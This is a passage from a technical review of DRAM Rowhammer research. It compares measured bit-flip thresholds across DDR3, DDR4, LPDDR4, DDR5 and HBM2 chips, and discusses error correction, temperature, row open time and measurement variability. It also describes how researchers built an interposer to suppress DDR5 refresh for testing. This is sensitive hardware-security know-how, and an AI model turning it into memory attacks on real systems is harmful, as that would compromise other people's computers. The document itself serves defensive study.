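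The researchers suggest that disturbance may reach farther because cells are packed more tightly or because rows share more internal structures. In either case, a defence that refreshes only the immediate neighbours of a hammered row would miss some vulnerable rows.

Server memory typically protects each 64-bit word with a code that corrects one wrong bit and detects two, so it cannot correct a word with two or more flips. In the worst module of 2014, 181,856 words had two vulnerable cells, 2,248 had three and 18 had four. Scattering the module's 10 million vulnerable cells at random over its 268 million words would give similar counts of about 182,000, 2,300 and 21. The large number of vulnerable cells is therefore enough to explain why some words have several.

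In 2020, Kim, Patel and colleagues found up to four flips in a 64-bit word when only one bit in a million had flipped. If flips were scattered at random in a chip without error correction, four would almost never land in the same word at that rate. One possible reason is that weak cells are clustered. Another is the on-die error correction in the LPDDR4 chips. It hides lone flips, so more cells had failed than the tester could see, and it can also corrupt a healthy bit when there are more errors than it can correct.

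The researchers also estimated how much error correction would raise the threshold. They recorded the hammer counts at which the first 64-bit word with one, two and three flips appeared. With a code that corrects one error per word, the first failure to reach the system is the first word with two flips. That word appeared at up to 2.78 times the hammer count of the first single flip in DDR4, and up to 1.65 times in new DDR3. At best, single-error correction would therefore raise the weakest DDR4 threshold from 10,000 to about 27,800 hammers. Correcting a second error brought a smaller further gain in DDR4 but continued to help in new DDR3. The researchers left out LPDDR4 because its on-die ECC had already altered the results.

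### Other explanations for the fall

Kim, Patel and colleagues sorted the DDR3 and DDR4 chips into "old" and "new" by manufacturing, datasheet and purchase dates, but also by how the chips behaved under hammering. Comparing the two groups is therefore partly circular, since a chip could count as new partly because its bits flipped easily.

The study's appendix makes it possible to check this, because it lists a date and a lowest threshold for most batches of modules. The dates alone would put every dated module into the same group. They also show much the same trend:

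- Maker A's DDR4 modules from February 2017 failed at 17,500 hammers, and every batch from May 2019 to February 2020 failed at 10,000 or 12,500.
- Maker C's DDR4 fell from 147,500 in late 2016 to 87,000 in March 2017 and to between 52,500 and 63,000 in 2019.
- Maker B's DDR3 had no flips below 150,000 hammers until the end of 2013, and failed at 33,500 and 22,400 in two batches from mid-2015.

Circular sorting therefore does not explain the fall, although it may affect some entries in the table. Maker C's lowest DDR4 value, 40,000, comes from undated modules. Without them, maker C's fall from old to new would be 1.7-fold instead of 2.2-fold. None of maker B's five DDR4 modules has a date.

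Kim, Patel and colleagues name two exceptions to the trend and suspect that they put some chips in the wrong group. One is maker B's DDR4, where thresholds generally rose from old to new even though the lowest fell from 30,000 to 25,000. This comparison covers only three old modules and two new ones, so it is weak evidence for or against the trend. The other exception, maker A's DDR3, is harder to explain as a sorting error because all of its modules have dates. Its lowest threshold was 69,200 in August 2012, 85,000 in April 2014 and 155,000 in June 2015. This rise may be real, since the 2014 study found a similar pattern in its flip counts, which worsened suddenly and then gradually improved.

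Sample size also affects a minimum. The largest fall within one memory type was in maker A's LPDDR4, where the minimum went from 43,200 hammers among 12 chips at the 1x node to 4,800 among 184 chips at the 1y node. Even if the two nodes were equally vulnerable, there would be a 94% chance that the weakest of the 196 chips was a 1y chip, so the lower minimum alone is weak evidence that 1y chips are more vulnerable.

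The size of the drop is much stronger evidence. If the number of flips rises with the sixth or seventh power of the hammer count, as it did in the 2014 modules, testing 15 times as many cells lowers the expected minimum threshold by a factor of about 1.5. The observed minimum fell by a factor of 9, which leaves a factor of about 6 for the change of node. This estimate uses the exponent from DDR3 and treats all chips at a node as alike, so a few unusually weak chips in the larger sample could account for more of the drop. But Kim, Patel and colleagues found lower thresholds across the distribution of 1y chips, not only in the weakest one.

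On-die ECC hid the first flips in every LPDDR4 chip, which introduces an error in the opposite direction. In DDR3 and DDR4, more than 97% of the vulnerable cells became steadily more likely to flip as the hammer count rose. In LPDDR4, only about half did, because ECC can hide a previously visible flip when the pattern of errors in its word changes.

If on-die ECC helped as much as single-error correction could in the best DDR4 case, the weakest cell would have flipped at about 1,700 hammers without it, and the fall from old DDR3 would be 40-fold. The real effect is probably smaller, because on-die ECC protects 128-bit words, and a longer word is more likely to contain two flips. Even a smaller effect would suggest that the 14.4-fold figure is too low. On-die ECC matters less for the comparison between the two LPDDR4 nodes, since both had it.

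The 14.4-fold figure also combines several changes, because the technology node, the memory type and the test equipment all differed between old DDR3 and 1y LPDDR4. Kim and colleagues' slides on the 2020 study list a separate test setup for each of the three memory types. The researchers argue that the results are comparable because they identified the true neighbours of each row, activated the rows as fast as each chip allowed and switched off other sources of interference. These steps reduce the risk of measurement error, but they cannot separate the effect of smaller cells from other differences between a DDR3 chip for computers and an LPDDR4 chip for phones.

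Comparisons within one memory type come closer to isolating the effect of the process node. Across all makers, the lowest threshold fell from older to newer nodes by a factor of 3.1 in DDR3, 1.75 in DDR4 and 3.5 in LPDDR4. But the DDR3 and LPDDR4 figures each compare one maker's weakest chip with another's.

### What survives the objections

Very weak chips certainly exist, because a single chip is enough to show that 4,800 hammers can flip a bit. A larger sample or direct access to the uncorrected data could only lower that figure. The finding that chips became more vulnerable between about 2012 and 2020 is also well supported. The trend appears in dated DDR3 modules from two makers, dated DDR4 modules from two makers, and LPDDR4 chips whose nodes the researchers knew. The rise in DDR4 flip rates does not depend on any single cell.

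The size of the fall is much less certain. The best available comparison of the weakest old chip with the weakest new one gives a factor of 14.4, but a weaker DDR3 module would reduce it and the uncorrected LPDDR4 data would increase it. The factor also describes the extremes of a sample from three makers, not the typical chip. In the new DDR4 group alone, the makers' lowest thresholds ranged from 10,000 to 40,000 hammers.

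The data do not support a steady rate of decline either. No maker's thresholds fall at every step from old DDR3 to the newest LPDDR4, and the largest steps often coincide with a change of memory type or a very uneven sample. *DAPPER* mentions projections below 1,000, and *QPRAC* recommends preparing for 100 or lower. It may be prudent to design for these thresholds, but extrapolating from the 2020 table would be a poor way to predict when chips will reach them.

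## Measurements since 2020 in DDR4, DDR5 and stacked memory

Rowhammer thresholds have continued to fall since 2020, at least in DDR4. The weakest DDR4 chip in the 2020 study failed at 10,000 hammers, and more recent tests have found rows that fail at about 4,000. Most of that drop had already happened in chips from the end of 2020. Researchers have managed to test only a few newer types of memory, and the two DDR5 modules and six HBM2 stacks they tested all withstood more hammering than the weakest recent DDR4 chips.

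### DDR4 chips from 2017 to 2024

Outsiders often can't find out which technology node a DDR4 chip comes from, but they can usually find its density in gigabits and its die revision, a letter that changes when the maker redesigns the chip. In *Spatial Variation-Aware Read Disturbance Defenses*, Yağlıkçı, Tuğrul and colleagues (2024) assume that two chips from one maker share a node only if their densities and die revisions both match. Comparing die revisions is therefore the closest substitute for comparing nodes.

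In *PuDHammer*, Yüksel, Sood and colleagues (2025) list counts for 316 DDR4 chips on 40 modules. They mainly study computing inside the memory by opening several rows almost at once, which can flip bits after as few as 26 operations. An ordinary memory controller never does this because it breaks the chip's timing rules. For comparison, they also hammered the modules in the usual double-sided way, and the table shows the lowest count from those runs.

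The last column comes from the 2024 study, which covers 144 chips on 15 modules. Yağlıkçı and colleagues tested every row in four banks of each module, but only at 14 fixed hammer counts, so each of their results is a range. If the weakest row did not fail at 4,096 hammers but failed at 8,192, the threshold lies between those counts. All counts are in hammers, and the dates and module numbers refer to the chips Yüksel and colleagues tested.

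| Maker | Density and revision | Date | Modules | Yüksel and colleagues | Yağlıkçı and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | 4 Gb B | March 2017 | 1 | 126,000 | – |
| Micron | 16 Gb E | November 2020 | 4 | 4,890 | 4,096 to 8,192 |
| Micron | 16 Gb F | September 2022 | 4 | 4,123 | – |
| Micron | 8 Gb R | March 2024 | 2 | 3,840 | – |
| Samsung | 4 Gb C | May 2019 | 1 | 8,940 | – |
| Samsung | 16 Gb A | March 2022 | 1 | 6,700 | – |
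| Samsung | 16 Gb B | April 2023 | 5 | 6,150 | – |
| Samsung | 16 Gb C | February 2024 | 1 | 6,810 | – |
| SK Hynix | 4 Gb A | unknown | 1 | 38,450 | – |
| SK Hynix | 8 Gb A | October 2018 | 8 | 25,000 | – |
| SK Hynix | 8 Gb D | unknown | 6 | 7,580 | 12,288 to 16,384 |
| SK Hynix | 16 Gb C | December 2023 | 2 | 6,250 | 8,192 to 12,288 |
| Nanya | 8 Gb C | November 2020 | 3 | 31,290 | – |

The table leaves out one entry from *PuDHammer*, a Samsung 4 Gb chip whose listed part numbers belong to a Micron module. It also leaves out six revisions that only Yağlıkçı and colleagues tested, none of which failed at 8,192 hammers.

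In 2020, the lowest DDR4 counts of the three major makers were 10,000, 25,000 and 40,000. All six revisions in the table dated 2022 or later, which include chips from all three makers, failed below 7,000. These results are better evidence of a continued fall than the record low of 3,840, because they do not depend on one unusually weak row.

The timing of the fall is less clear. Micron's chips from November 2020 already failed at 4,890 hammers, about half the lowest DDR4 count in the 2020 study. Over the next three years and four months, Micron's minimum fell by only another 21%, to 3,840. Olgun and colleagues report in *DiscoRD* that the lowest threshold in a single bank can vary by about that much between repeated measurements. Samsung's three 16 Gb revisions show no trend, with 6,700 hammers in 2022, 6,150 in 2023 and 6,810 in 2024. Most of the drop from 10,000 may therefore have come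 with a generation of chips that was just reaching the market when Kim, Patel and colleagues finished their tests.

Chip density predicts these results poorly. The lowest count comes from an 8 Gb chip, and Samsung's 4 Gb chip from 2019 failed at a far lower count than SK Hynix's 8 Gb chip from 2018. The manufacturer matters more. Modules from Nanya, a smaller manufacturer, withstood more than six times as many hammers as Micron's 16 Gb E modules from the same week of 2020.

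Even chips of the same revision can have quite different minima. SK Hynix's 8 Gb D chips failed at 7,580 hammers in one study and survived 12,288 in the other. The published data do not show whether different batches or different test conditions explain the gap.

Differences in method could also account for some of the fall since 2020. Kim, Patel and colleagues tested at 50 °C, while Yağlıkçı and colleagues tested at 80 °C. Temperature is unlikely to explain much, because when Yağlıkçı and colleagues repeated their test at 50 °C on about 5,000 rows, the overall flip rate changed by less than 0.5%. However, the overall flip rate is weak evidence about the single weakest row. The step size may matter a little more. Maker A's DDR4 thresholds from 2020 are all multiples of 2,500, so its weakest chip may have failed somewhat below the recorded 10,000.

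The newer studies also overlap. The 2024 and 2025 studies both include a Micron 16 Gb E module with the same part number and production week. *DiscoRD* covers SK Hynix 16 Gb C chips from the same week of 2023 as those in the table, and one bank of them failed at between 7,200 and 8,250 hammers. These results agree reasonably well, but some may come from the same modules, in which case they provide less confirmation than tests on different modules would.

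The lowest hammer count to cause a failure in any memory type has fallen by only 20% since 2020, when the weakest LPDDR4 chip failed at 4,800 hammers. The total fall from the 69,200 hammers of old DDR3 is now 18-fold, up from 14.4-fold in 2020.

### Two DDR5 modules on an ordinary PC

Testing DDR5 on an ordinary PC is difficult because desktop processors have no setting that turns refresh off. *REFault* (Gloor, Jattke and Razavi, 2025) describes a custom-built interposer that gets around this. This small circuit board sits between the memory module and its slot and alters commands on their way to the chip. The parts for one interposer and its controller cost about $144 at the prices the researchers paid for ten sets.

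An earlier interposer for DDR4 corrupted each refresh command so that it failed a parity check and the chip ignored it. DDR5 has no parity signal for commands, so the chip acts on whatever it receives. Gloor and colleagues therefore had to turn each refresh command into a different valid command that was harmless.

DDR5 encodes commands as high and low voltages on 14 wires. The codes for a refresh and for precharging one bank differ only on wire CA3, which is low for a refresh and high for a precharge. If the interposer holds CA3 high, the chip receives a precharge command in place of every refresh. This is harmless when no row is open, because the standard allows precharging a bank that is already closed. Holding CA3 high also disables RFM commands.

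The same wire also carries two bits of the row number during an activation, and holding it high sets both bits to 1. The rows on either side of a victim row always differ in one of those bits, so the processor can no longer open both by their normal numbers. Gloor and colleagues got around this by exploiting how two of the three major makers renumber rows inside their chips. In those chips, the row that the processor calls 15 is physically row 9. Opening rows 7 and 15 therefore hammers both sides of row 8, and both numbers have the required bit set.

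The PC ran a modified version of Memtest86+, a memory tester that works without an operating system. The interposer blocked refresh for 10 ms at a time while the program hammered a pair of rows. Blocking refresh for much longer usually crashed the PC. Even at 10 ms, only 33% to 41% of attempts succeeded, so a separate server restarted the PC after each crash. Testing 128 rows of one module took about 54 hours.

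In a first trial, 20,000 activations of each aggressor row flipped bits. The flips appeared only next to the hammered rows, and none appeared when the researchers blocked refresh without hammering, which rules out ordinary leakage. For the main measurement, they started each row at 40,000 hammers and lowered the count until the flips stopped, with a final step size of 1,000. They tested a Micron module from January 2022 and a Samsung module from September 2022.

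Both modules had a lowest count of 16,000. The average over the 128 rows was 21,000 for Micron and 22,000 for Samsung.

The paper's abstract reports 16,000 activations. This figure is per aggressor row, because Gloor and colleagues' description of the experiment counts one activation of each aggressor row as one hammer. The total is therefore 32,000. The weakest DDR4 chip of 2020 failed at 10,000 activations per row (20,000 in total), and the weakest recent one failed at 3,840 per row (7,680 in total).

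A sample of 128 rows will usually miss a module's weakest rows, so the DDR5 minimum, four times that of the weakest recent DDR4, is too high for a fair comparison. Averages depend much less on the number of rows. Yüksel and colleagues found averages of 9,000 to 10,000 hammers for Micron's three most recent DDR4 revisions and about 15,000 for Samsung's. On average, Micron's DDR5 module withstood a little over twice as much hammering as its recent DDR4, and Samsung's about one and a half times as much.

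On-die ECC, which DDR5 chips have and the DDR4 chips lacked, could account for this remaining difference. If it raised the threshold by a factor of 2.78, the best case for single-error correction in the DDR4 tests of 2020, the first cell in the DDR5 sample would have flipped at about 5,800 hammers. The real effect is probably smaller, so this is a rough lower estimate.

Gloor and colleagues conclude that DDR5 resists Rowhammer better because of better defences, not better cells. The evidence from the two modules they tested supports the claim about defences. About 667,000 activations fit into DDR5's 32 ms refresh window, roughly 20 times the 32,000 that flipped a bit. Periodic refresh alone would not protect such cells, so if these modules are hard to attack, something else must be protecting them. Researchers first reported bit flips on a DDR5 machine only in 2024.

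The claim about the cells is weaker. Gloor and colleagues say that the threshold "has not improved compared to DDR4 devices", but judging by the averages, it may have improved slightly, unless on-die ECC explains the difference. The scaling argument would predict that DDR5 cells are worse than DDR4 cells, but the experiment does not show that either.

Two modules from a single year also can't represent DDR5 as a whole. The third major maker does not renumber its rows in this way, so the researchers could hammer its chips from one side only. They saw no flips with up to 90,000 activations, but could not tell whether the chips were stronger, on-die ECC had hidden the flips or the setup had failed. Single-sided hammering is also less effective, so the result doesn't show that the third maker's cells are better.

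### HBM2

High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) stacks several DRAM dies and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. It sits next to graphics processors and other accelerators that need to move a lot of data quickly. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) tested six stacks of HBM2, an older generation of HBM, on commercial FPGA boards with the memory built in.

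Their method closely followed the DDR4 tests. They used four data patterns and took the lowest of five results for each row. They could also switch off HBM2's error correction with a setting in the chip, which was impossible for the LPDDR4 chips of 2020. Each stack has eight channels, which work like separate memories. They measured thresholds in all eight, covering about 147,000 rows per stack.

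The weakest row failed at 14,531 activations of each neighbour, or 29,062 in total, which took 1.3 ms. The lowest counts in the other five stacks were 15,500 (twice), 16,611, 17,164 and 18,087. These are close to the lowest count for DDR5 and nearly four times the lowest count for DDR4. *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Refresh Latency* (Olgun, Tuğrul and colleagues, 2025) describes HBM2 as no less vulnerable than modern DDR4, citing earlier work. This was fair compared with the 10,000 hammers of 2020, but it no longer fits the first-flip counts of the weakest DDR4 chips.

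The stack containing the row with the lowest threshold had the smallest average share of flipped cells of the six. With 256K activations of each neighbour and the most harmful pattern, an average of 0.80% of the cells in its rows flipped, compared with 1.28% in the stack with the highest average.

Flip rates usually varied more between channels within a stack than between whole stacks. In one stack, the average flip rate varied by 0.88 percentage points between channels, while the averages for whole stacks varied by 0.38 points with the same data pattern. In another stack, the worst channel had twice the flip rate of the best. Channels tended to behave alike in pairs, and the researchers suspect that each group of similar channels sits on the same die. If so, a stack may combine dies of quite different quality. The weakest channels differed from stack to stack, so a tester can't just check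 the same channel in each one.

The study provides little evidence about a trend over time because it covered only one generation of HBM and the maker did not disclose when it had produced the stacks. The researchers could only estimate the stacks' ages from their purchase dates, which ranged from three months to almost three years before the tests. They controlled the temperature of only one stack, at 82 °C, though the temperatures of the others stayed stable.

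### Why so few counts are public

None of these studies gives a threshold for LPDDR5, HBM3 or any DDR5 module from after 2022. Such measurements may exist elsewhere, but recent lab tests have used older memory. *ScaleDisturb* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of 196 DDR4 chips and three HBM2 stacks. The chips in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (July 2026) are all DDR4. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports a minimum threshold of about 12,300 activations per aggressor row for the GDDR6 memory of one graphics card.

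The simplest remedy would be for manufacturers to publish their thresholds. Industry standards specify how long a cell must hold its data between refreshes, so a buyer can return a chip that fails to do so, but they set no threshold for hammering. A manufacturer can therefore sell a chip that fails at 4,000 hammers as compliant, and the buyer has no number to compare it with.

Manufacturers presumably have such numbers. A DDR5 chip with PRAC must alert the memory controller when a row's counter reaches a set share of the threshold, between 70% and 100%, so someone has to choose that threshold. Yağlıkçı and colleagues suggest that manufacturers might not benefit from publishing detailed knowledge of the weakness. A low figure could put off customers and help attackers, and the manufacturer could be held to a high one.

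Outsiders therefore have to measure thresholds themselves. DRAM Bender, the open-source test platform behind most recent studies, works with DDR4 and HBM2, but Yüksel and colleagues write that no robust open-source equivalent exists for DDR5 or any generation of LPDDR, which makes experiments on those memories extremely difficult. *REFault* shows that a cheap substitute is possible for DDR5, but at its rate of 128 rows in 54 hours, testing one bank of 65,536 rows would take more than three years.

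Thorough testing is slow even with good equipment. A factory test of a chip lasts seconds to minutes, but according to *DiscoRD*, measuring the thresholds of all its rows thousands of times under different conditions could take months.

The recent DDR4 and HBM2 studies all come from one group at ETH Zurich and its partners, and *REFault* comes from another group at the same university. The studies use the same counting conventions, so their results are easy to compare. However, an error in the shared equipment or method could affect almost every recent figure, and the choice of modules reflects what one laboratory could buy.

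### Assumed thresholds of 1,000 and below

Papers that propose defences often assume much lower thresholds than anyone has measured with ordinary hammering. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026), which proposes counting disturbance at the victim row, speculates that the latest DDR5 chips have a threshold of about 500. Qureshi (2025), in *AutoRFM*, treats thresholds of 800 and higher as current and presents a design that can handle a threshold of 74. Olgun, Tuğrul and colleagues simulate five defences at thresholds as low as 32.

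The lowest measured DDR4 count, 3,840, is nearly eight times the 500 in *RVC* and about 50 times the 74 in *AutoRFM*. For DDR5, the measured 16,000 is 32 times the assumed 500, and the rough estimate of 5,800 without on-die ECC is still more than 11 times that figure. Chips from after 2022 could be weaker, but a fall to 500 within a few years would be much steeper than any fall in the DDR4 record.

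The main argument for the low values is the past trend. Qureshi cites the fall from 139,000 to 4,800 and charts it with a question mark at the end. *AutoRFM* cites no measured count below 4,800.

How soon the trend would reach 500 depends almost entirely on the starting point. From old DDR3 in August 2012 to Micron's DDR4 in March 2024, the lowest count fell from 69,200 to 3,840, halving about every 2.8 years. At that rate, it would reach 500 in about 2032. Micron's own chips fell from 4,890 to 3,840 between November 2020 and March 2024, a rate of one halving every 9.6 years or so, which would bring the count to 500 in about 2052. Neither date is a serious forecast, since makers also change the cell design, but the 20-year gap shows how little the existing data constrain an extrapolation.

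Rows that stay open for longer provide a better argument for setting a defence below 1,000. Every count so far is for an aggressor row that closes as quickly as the standard allows. In the HBM2 study, the researchers also kept rows open for 3.9 µs per activation, the normal interval between refresh commands. The lowest count among the rows in that test fell from 29,183 to 335. At 35.1 µs, the longest time the standard permits, it fell to 123. This argument needs no assumption about future memory, because the researchers measured these counts on real chips within one refresh window.

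Olgun, Tuğrul and colleagues note that a defence which only counts activations can also stop this kind of disturbance if its designer sets it for a threshold below 1,000. A low setting can therefore be sensible for today's chips even though they withstand thousands of ordinary hammers. Readers may confuse this setting with the point at which the chip fails if a paper calls it "the Rowhammer threshold".

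This argument does not cover every low figure. *AutoRFM* excludes long open times from its threat model because other techniques can handle them, so its target of 74 depends on the expectation that ordinary thresholds will keep falling. Designing for that possibility may still be reasonable, since a memory standard stays in use for many years and is hard to change once chips are on sale.

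## Why one chip has no single threshold

Every threshold quoted so far is the lowest result from one particular set of tests. Other rows of the same chip fail at other activation counts, and the count for a given row changes with the temperature, the stored data and the timing of the activations. It also changes when a tester repeats the same measurement. A chip therefore has a distribution of thresholds, and the lowest of them may be below the published minimum.

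### Strong and weak rows

A bank consists of subarrays, blocks of several hundred rows that share one set of amplifiers. In their 2024 study of 144 DDR4 chips, Yağlıkçı and colleagues found that thresholds differed by about an order of magnitude between rows of the same subarray. In one Micron module, the weakest rows failed at 12,288 hammers and the strongest at 98,304. Because the researchers tested only 14 hammer counts, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 12.

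Few rows are very weak. In *A Deeper Look into RowHammer's Sensitivities* (2021), Orosa, Yağlıkçı and colleagues tested 248 DDR4 and 24 DDR3 chips and found that the weakest 5% of rows had about half the threshold of the other 95%. In the *DiscoRD* tests, Olgun and colleagues found that about 90% of rows withstood at least 1.5 to 2 times the lowest count, depending on the module.

Yağlıkçı and colleagues checked whether a row's address, or its distance from the sense amplifiers, predicted its threshold, which would let testers skip the stronger rows. They first had to find the edges of the subarrays, using the facts that a row at an edge has a neighbour on only one side and that data can be copied directly between rows only within a subarray. They then scored each feature on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction. No feature reached 0.8, and only four of the 15 modules, all from Samsung,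 had a feature that scored above 0.7.

The number of bit flips at a high hammer count rose and fell regularly along the bank in some modules, but the hammer count at which the first bit flipped did not. Different banks of one module had similar distributions. A tester can therefore learn the general shape of a module's distribution from one bank, but has to test every row to find the weakest.

Samples of several thousand rows are too small to find the minimum threshold. Bostancı and colleagues measured groups of 100 to 9,000 rows and found that the minimum kept changing up to the largest group in every module they examined this way. A typical DDR4 bank has 65,536 rows.

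### Temperature and stored data

Orosa and colleagues tested their chips from 50 to 90 °C in steps of 5 °C. A vulnerable cell usually flipped within one continuous range of temperatures, and the range differed from cell to cell. Depending on the maker, 9.6% to 29.8% of the vulnerable cells flipped at every temperature tested. But 0.4% of maker A's vulnerable cells flipped only at 70 °C, so a test at 50 °C or 80 °C alone would miss them.

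Heat can raise or lower a row's threshold. When maker A's chips warmed from 50 to 55 °C, the threshold rose in 65% of the rows and fell in the rest. At 90 °C, it was higher than at 50 °C in only 45% of the rows. Orosa and colleagues suggest that each cell is most vulnerable near its own particular temperature, as an earlier simulation of charge traps had predicted. These opposite changes partly cancel out, so a chip's overall flip rate can stay almost constant while individual rows change considerably.

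The effect of temperature also depends on the data in the victim row. *ScaleDisturb* compared victim rows full of zeros with rows full of ones at 50 and 80 °C. With zeros, the higher temperature changed the average threshold by −11.2% to +5.1%, depending on the maker. With ones, and with aggressor rows that stayed open for a long time, it lowered the average by 25.4% to 78.8%.

The most harmful data pattern depends on how long rows stay open. SK Hynix rows full of ones needed 46% more activations to fail than rows full of zeros when open times were short, but 47% fewer when open times were longest. Samsung's chips showed a smaller reversal, and Micron's barely responded to the pattern. The reversal fits the mechanisms described earlier, since the first bits to fail under ordinary hammering flip from 0 to 1, while those that fail first under long open times flip mostly from 1 to 0.

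Studies choose their patterns differently, which can affect the minimum threshold they publish. Yağlıkçı and colleagues took the pattern that flipped the most bits in each row at 131,072 hammers and used it at all lower counts. Orosa and colleagues chose one pattern per module in a similar way. DDR4 tests by Luo and colleagues showed that the pattern that flips the most cells at a high count is not always the one that flips the first cell. Some thresholds in these 2021 and 2024 studies may therefore be higher than another pattern would have given.

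### How long the aggressor rows stay open

RowPress is the disturbance that an aggressor row causes by staying open rather than by opening often. The longer the row stays open after each activation, the fewer activations it takes to flip a bit.

Even a short increase in the time a row stays open lowers the threshold. Orosa and colleagues raised the open time from 34.5 to 154.5 ns, roughly long enough for 15 reads from the open row. The average threshold fell by 28.3% to 40.0%, depending on the maker, and the number of flips at a fixed hammer count rose 3.1- to 10.2-fold.

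A longer pause between activations has the opposite effect. When Orosa and colleagues kept the bank closed for 40.5 ns instead of 16.5 ns, the average threshold rose by between 24.7% and 50.1%. In the trap experiment described earlier, a longer pause at first made flips easier. The second aggressor row in double-sided hammering may explain the difference. Bostancı and colleagues suggest that after a short pause, more of the electrons released near the first aggressor remain when the second one opens, and the second row's field pulls them into the victim cell.

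In the usual double-sided version of RowPress, both aggressor rows stay open for the same time. Wang and colleagues kept the total open time constant but divided it unequally between the two rows. They tried 21 divisions, ranging from all the extra time on one aggressor to all of it on the other. They tested 512 rows in each of 20 DDR4 modules. For extra open times below 1.2 µs, the best division lowered a module's minimum threshold by 16.1% on average compared with equal times. At 7.8 µs, the reduction reached 52.4% in the most affected module. Three HBM2 chips were also vulnerable to the unequal pattern.

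Dividing the open time unequally between the two aggressors lowered the threshold by more than 10% in 37.5% of the DDR4 rows. About half of these rows failed sooner when the first aggressor stayed open longer, and the rest when the second did. This would make sense if the effect depends on which aggressor is the neighbouring wordline and which is the passing one for the row's weakest cell. Wang and colleagues propose that the fields of the two aggressors partly cancel when their open times are equal, but they have no device-level evidence for this yet.

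Their comparison slightly favours the new pattern, because the result for unequal times is the lowest of 63 measurements (three for each of 21 divisions), while the result for equal times is the lowest of only three. Repeated measurements vary, so the lowest of 63 would usually be below the lowest of three even if the division made no difference. Wang and colleagues checked one row more thoroughly, with 300 measurements for each division. Its average threshold was 18,944 activations with equal times, 21,678 with all the extra time on one aggressor and 16,598 with all the extra time on the other. The division therefore does affect the threshold in that row, but part of the 16.1% may come from the larger number of measurements.

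### Measuring the same row again

In *Variable Read Disturbance*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025) measured the thresholds of individual rows in 160 DDR4 and four HBM2 chips, repeating the measurement up to 100,000 times under constant conditions. For the longest series, they chose 14 fairly weak rows, each from a different module or HBM2 chip. They first estimated each row's threshold from ten measurements. For each later measurement, they started at half the estimate and raised the hammer count by 1% of the estimate at a time until a bit flipped.

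Every row's threshold varied, and in 79% of cases the value changed from one measurement to the next. One Micron row had 21 different values between roughly 7,000 and 9,000 hammers. The lowest value for one HBM2 row first appeared in measurement 16,926, and for one of the 14 rows it took until measurement 94,467. A shorter series could easily have missed these minimums, and a longer one might have found lower values.

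The results looked random and were consistent with a normal distribution, and the researchers found no repeating pattern that would let a tester predict the next value. If each measurement is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the expected minimum keeps falling as the number of measurements grows. Under its most variable test conditions, the median row's results had a standard deviation of about 3% of their mean. For a row with that much variation, the lowest of five measurements would be about 3.5% below the mean, the lowest of 1,000 about 10% below and the lowest of 100,000 about 13% below. By the same calculation, taking the lowest of 63 measurements instead of three would reduce the result by about 4.5%, which is a rough estimate of how much the extra attempts may have contributed in *ScaleDisturb*.

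In a broader test, Olgun and colleagues measured 150 rows per DDR4 module 1,000 times each, with several data patterns, open times and temperatures. They then calculated how likely a smaller number of measurements would have been to include the lowest of the 1,000 results. For the median row, the chances were:

| Measurements | Chance of including the lowest of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.1% |
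| 10 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10.0% |
| 500 | 75.3% |

For most rows, a tester can miss the exact minimum and still come close. For the median row, a single measurement was expected to be 5% to 8% above the minimum, depending on the maker. With 50 measurements, the average chance of coming within 10% of the minimum was 99.1%.

The main difficulty comes from a small number of rows whose thresholds vary much more than the rest. The worst row's threshold ranged from 3,242 to 11,498 hammers, a factor of 3.5. For the least predictable row, 50 measurements had a 4.5% chance of finding a value within 10% of the minimum. For one row, even 500 measurements and a 50% margin had a 25% chance of failing to cover the minimum. A few measurements are not enough to distinguish such a row from an ordinary one.

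The variation was somewhat greater in denser chips and later die revisions. Between Micron's older and newer designs, the expected error of a single measurement rose from 6% to 8% for the median row and from 45% to 78% for the worst row. If this trend continues, the minimum threshold will become harder to measure as it falls.

The cause is still uncertain. Olgun and colleagues suspect that charge traps fill and empty at random, so a cell leaks more at some times than at others. Even without hammering, DRAM cells vary unpredictably in how long they hold their charge, and researchers have offered a similar explanation for that. No device-level study has yet tested the idea for Rowhammer.

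Exhaustive testing would take too long. Testing every row of a 262,144-row bank once, at 8,000 hammers with four data patterns and three temperatures, takes about 39 minutes. Measuring each row 94,467 times would take about 29 days for one bank, even with one pattern, one temperature and a threshold of only 1,000.

### Estimating a module's minimum from one measurement

A defence that uses one setting for the whole module needs only the module's lowest threshold, which varies less than the threshold of the most erratic row. In *DiscoRD*, Olgun and colleagues measured each of 317,985 rows in 212 DDR4 chips 1,000 times. The lowest threshold among a bank's tested rows varied by 9.9% on average and by 21.0% at most.

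A bank's weakest row can change from one measurement to the next. In one Micron bank, the minimum threshold varied across measurements, and 12 rows failed at least once at or below its highest value. In another bank, one row was the weakest in 498 of the 1,000 measurements but only the 213th weakest in one of them. Disabling the few weakest rows after a single test would therefore leave others that might be just as weak later.

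*DiscoRD* proposes a quick method that allows for this uncertainty. The tester measures every row once, takes the lowest result and uses a statistical model to estimate how often error correction would fail to fix the remaining errors. A guardband, a margin below the measured minimum, can then reduce the risk. In these tests, a guardband of 21% would have prevented every flip the researchers observed at or below the highest bank minimum. They warn that other chips may need a larger one, since they tested only one row in sixteen and only 1,000 times.

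The model assumes that the one measurement happened to give the highest of the 1,000 minima, and that every row in the bank is then hammered to that count repeatedly. In one Micron module, up to five bits flipped in a single pass. Every 1,000 passes, the model adds 12 new places where flips can occur. An error becomes uncorrectable when two flips land in the same word of the error-correcting code.

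For the worst module, the first uncorrectable error came after an average of 14,200 hours, or about 19 months, of continuous hammering. For the best of the modules in which the model predicted any such errors, it took about 12 years. Scrubbing, which means reading through the memory and correcting any errors, makes two flips less likely to build up in one word. With a scrub every 65 hours and a much lower setting for any row that had flipped once, the worst module's average rose to 18.4 million hours, or about 2,100 years.

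These times also depend on temperature. In one module, the predicted time to an uncorrectable error was 12 times shorter at 80 °C than at 50 °C.

### The HARE model of a drifting threshold

In *HARE*, Bostancı and colleagues measured the minimum threshold of 3,000 rows per module 2,000 times. In one Micron module, the lowest value did not appear until measurement 1,539. They then simulated measuring a bank once, setting the defence accordingly and never checking again.

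Each simulation covers one bank of 65,536 rows. The model draws a measured threshold for every row from test data, then divides it by a drift ratio, also drawn from test data, to get the count at which the row will really fail. The defence counts activations and refreshes a row's neighbours when the count reaches its setting:

setting = lowest measured threshold × (1 − guardband)

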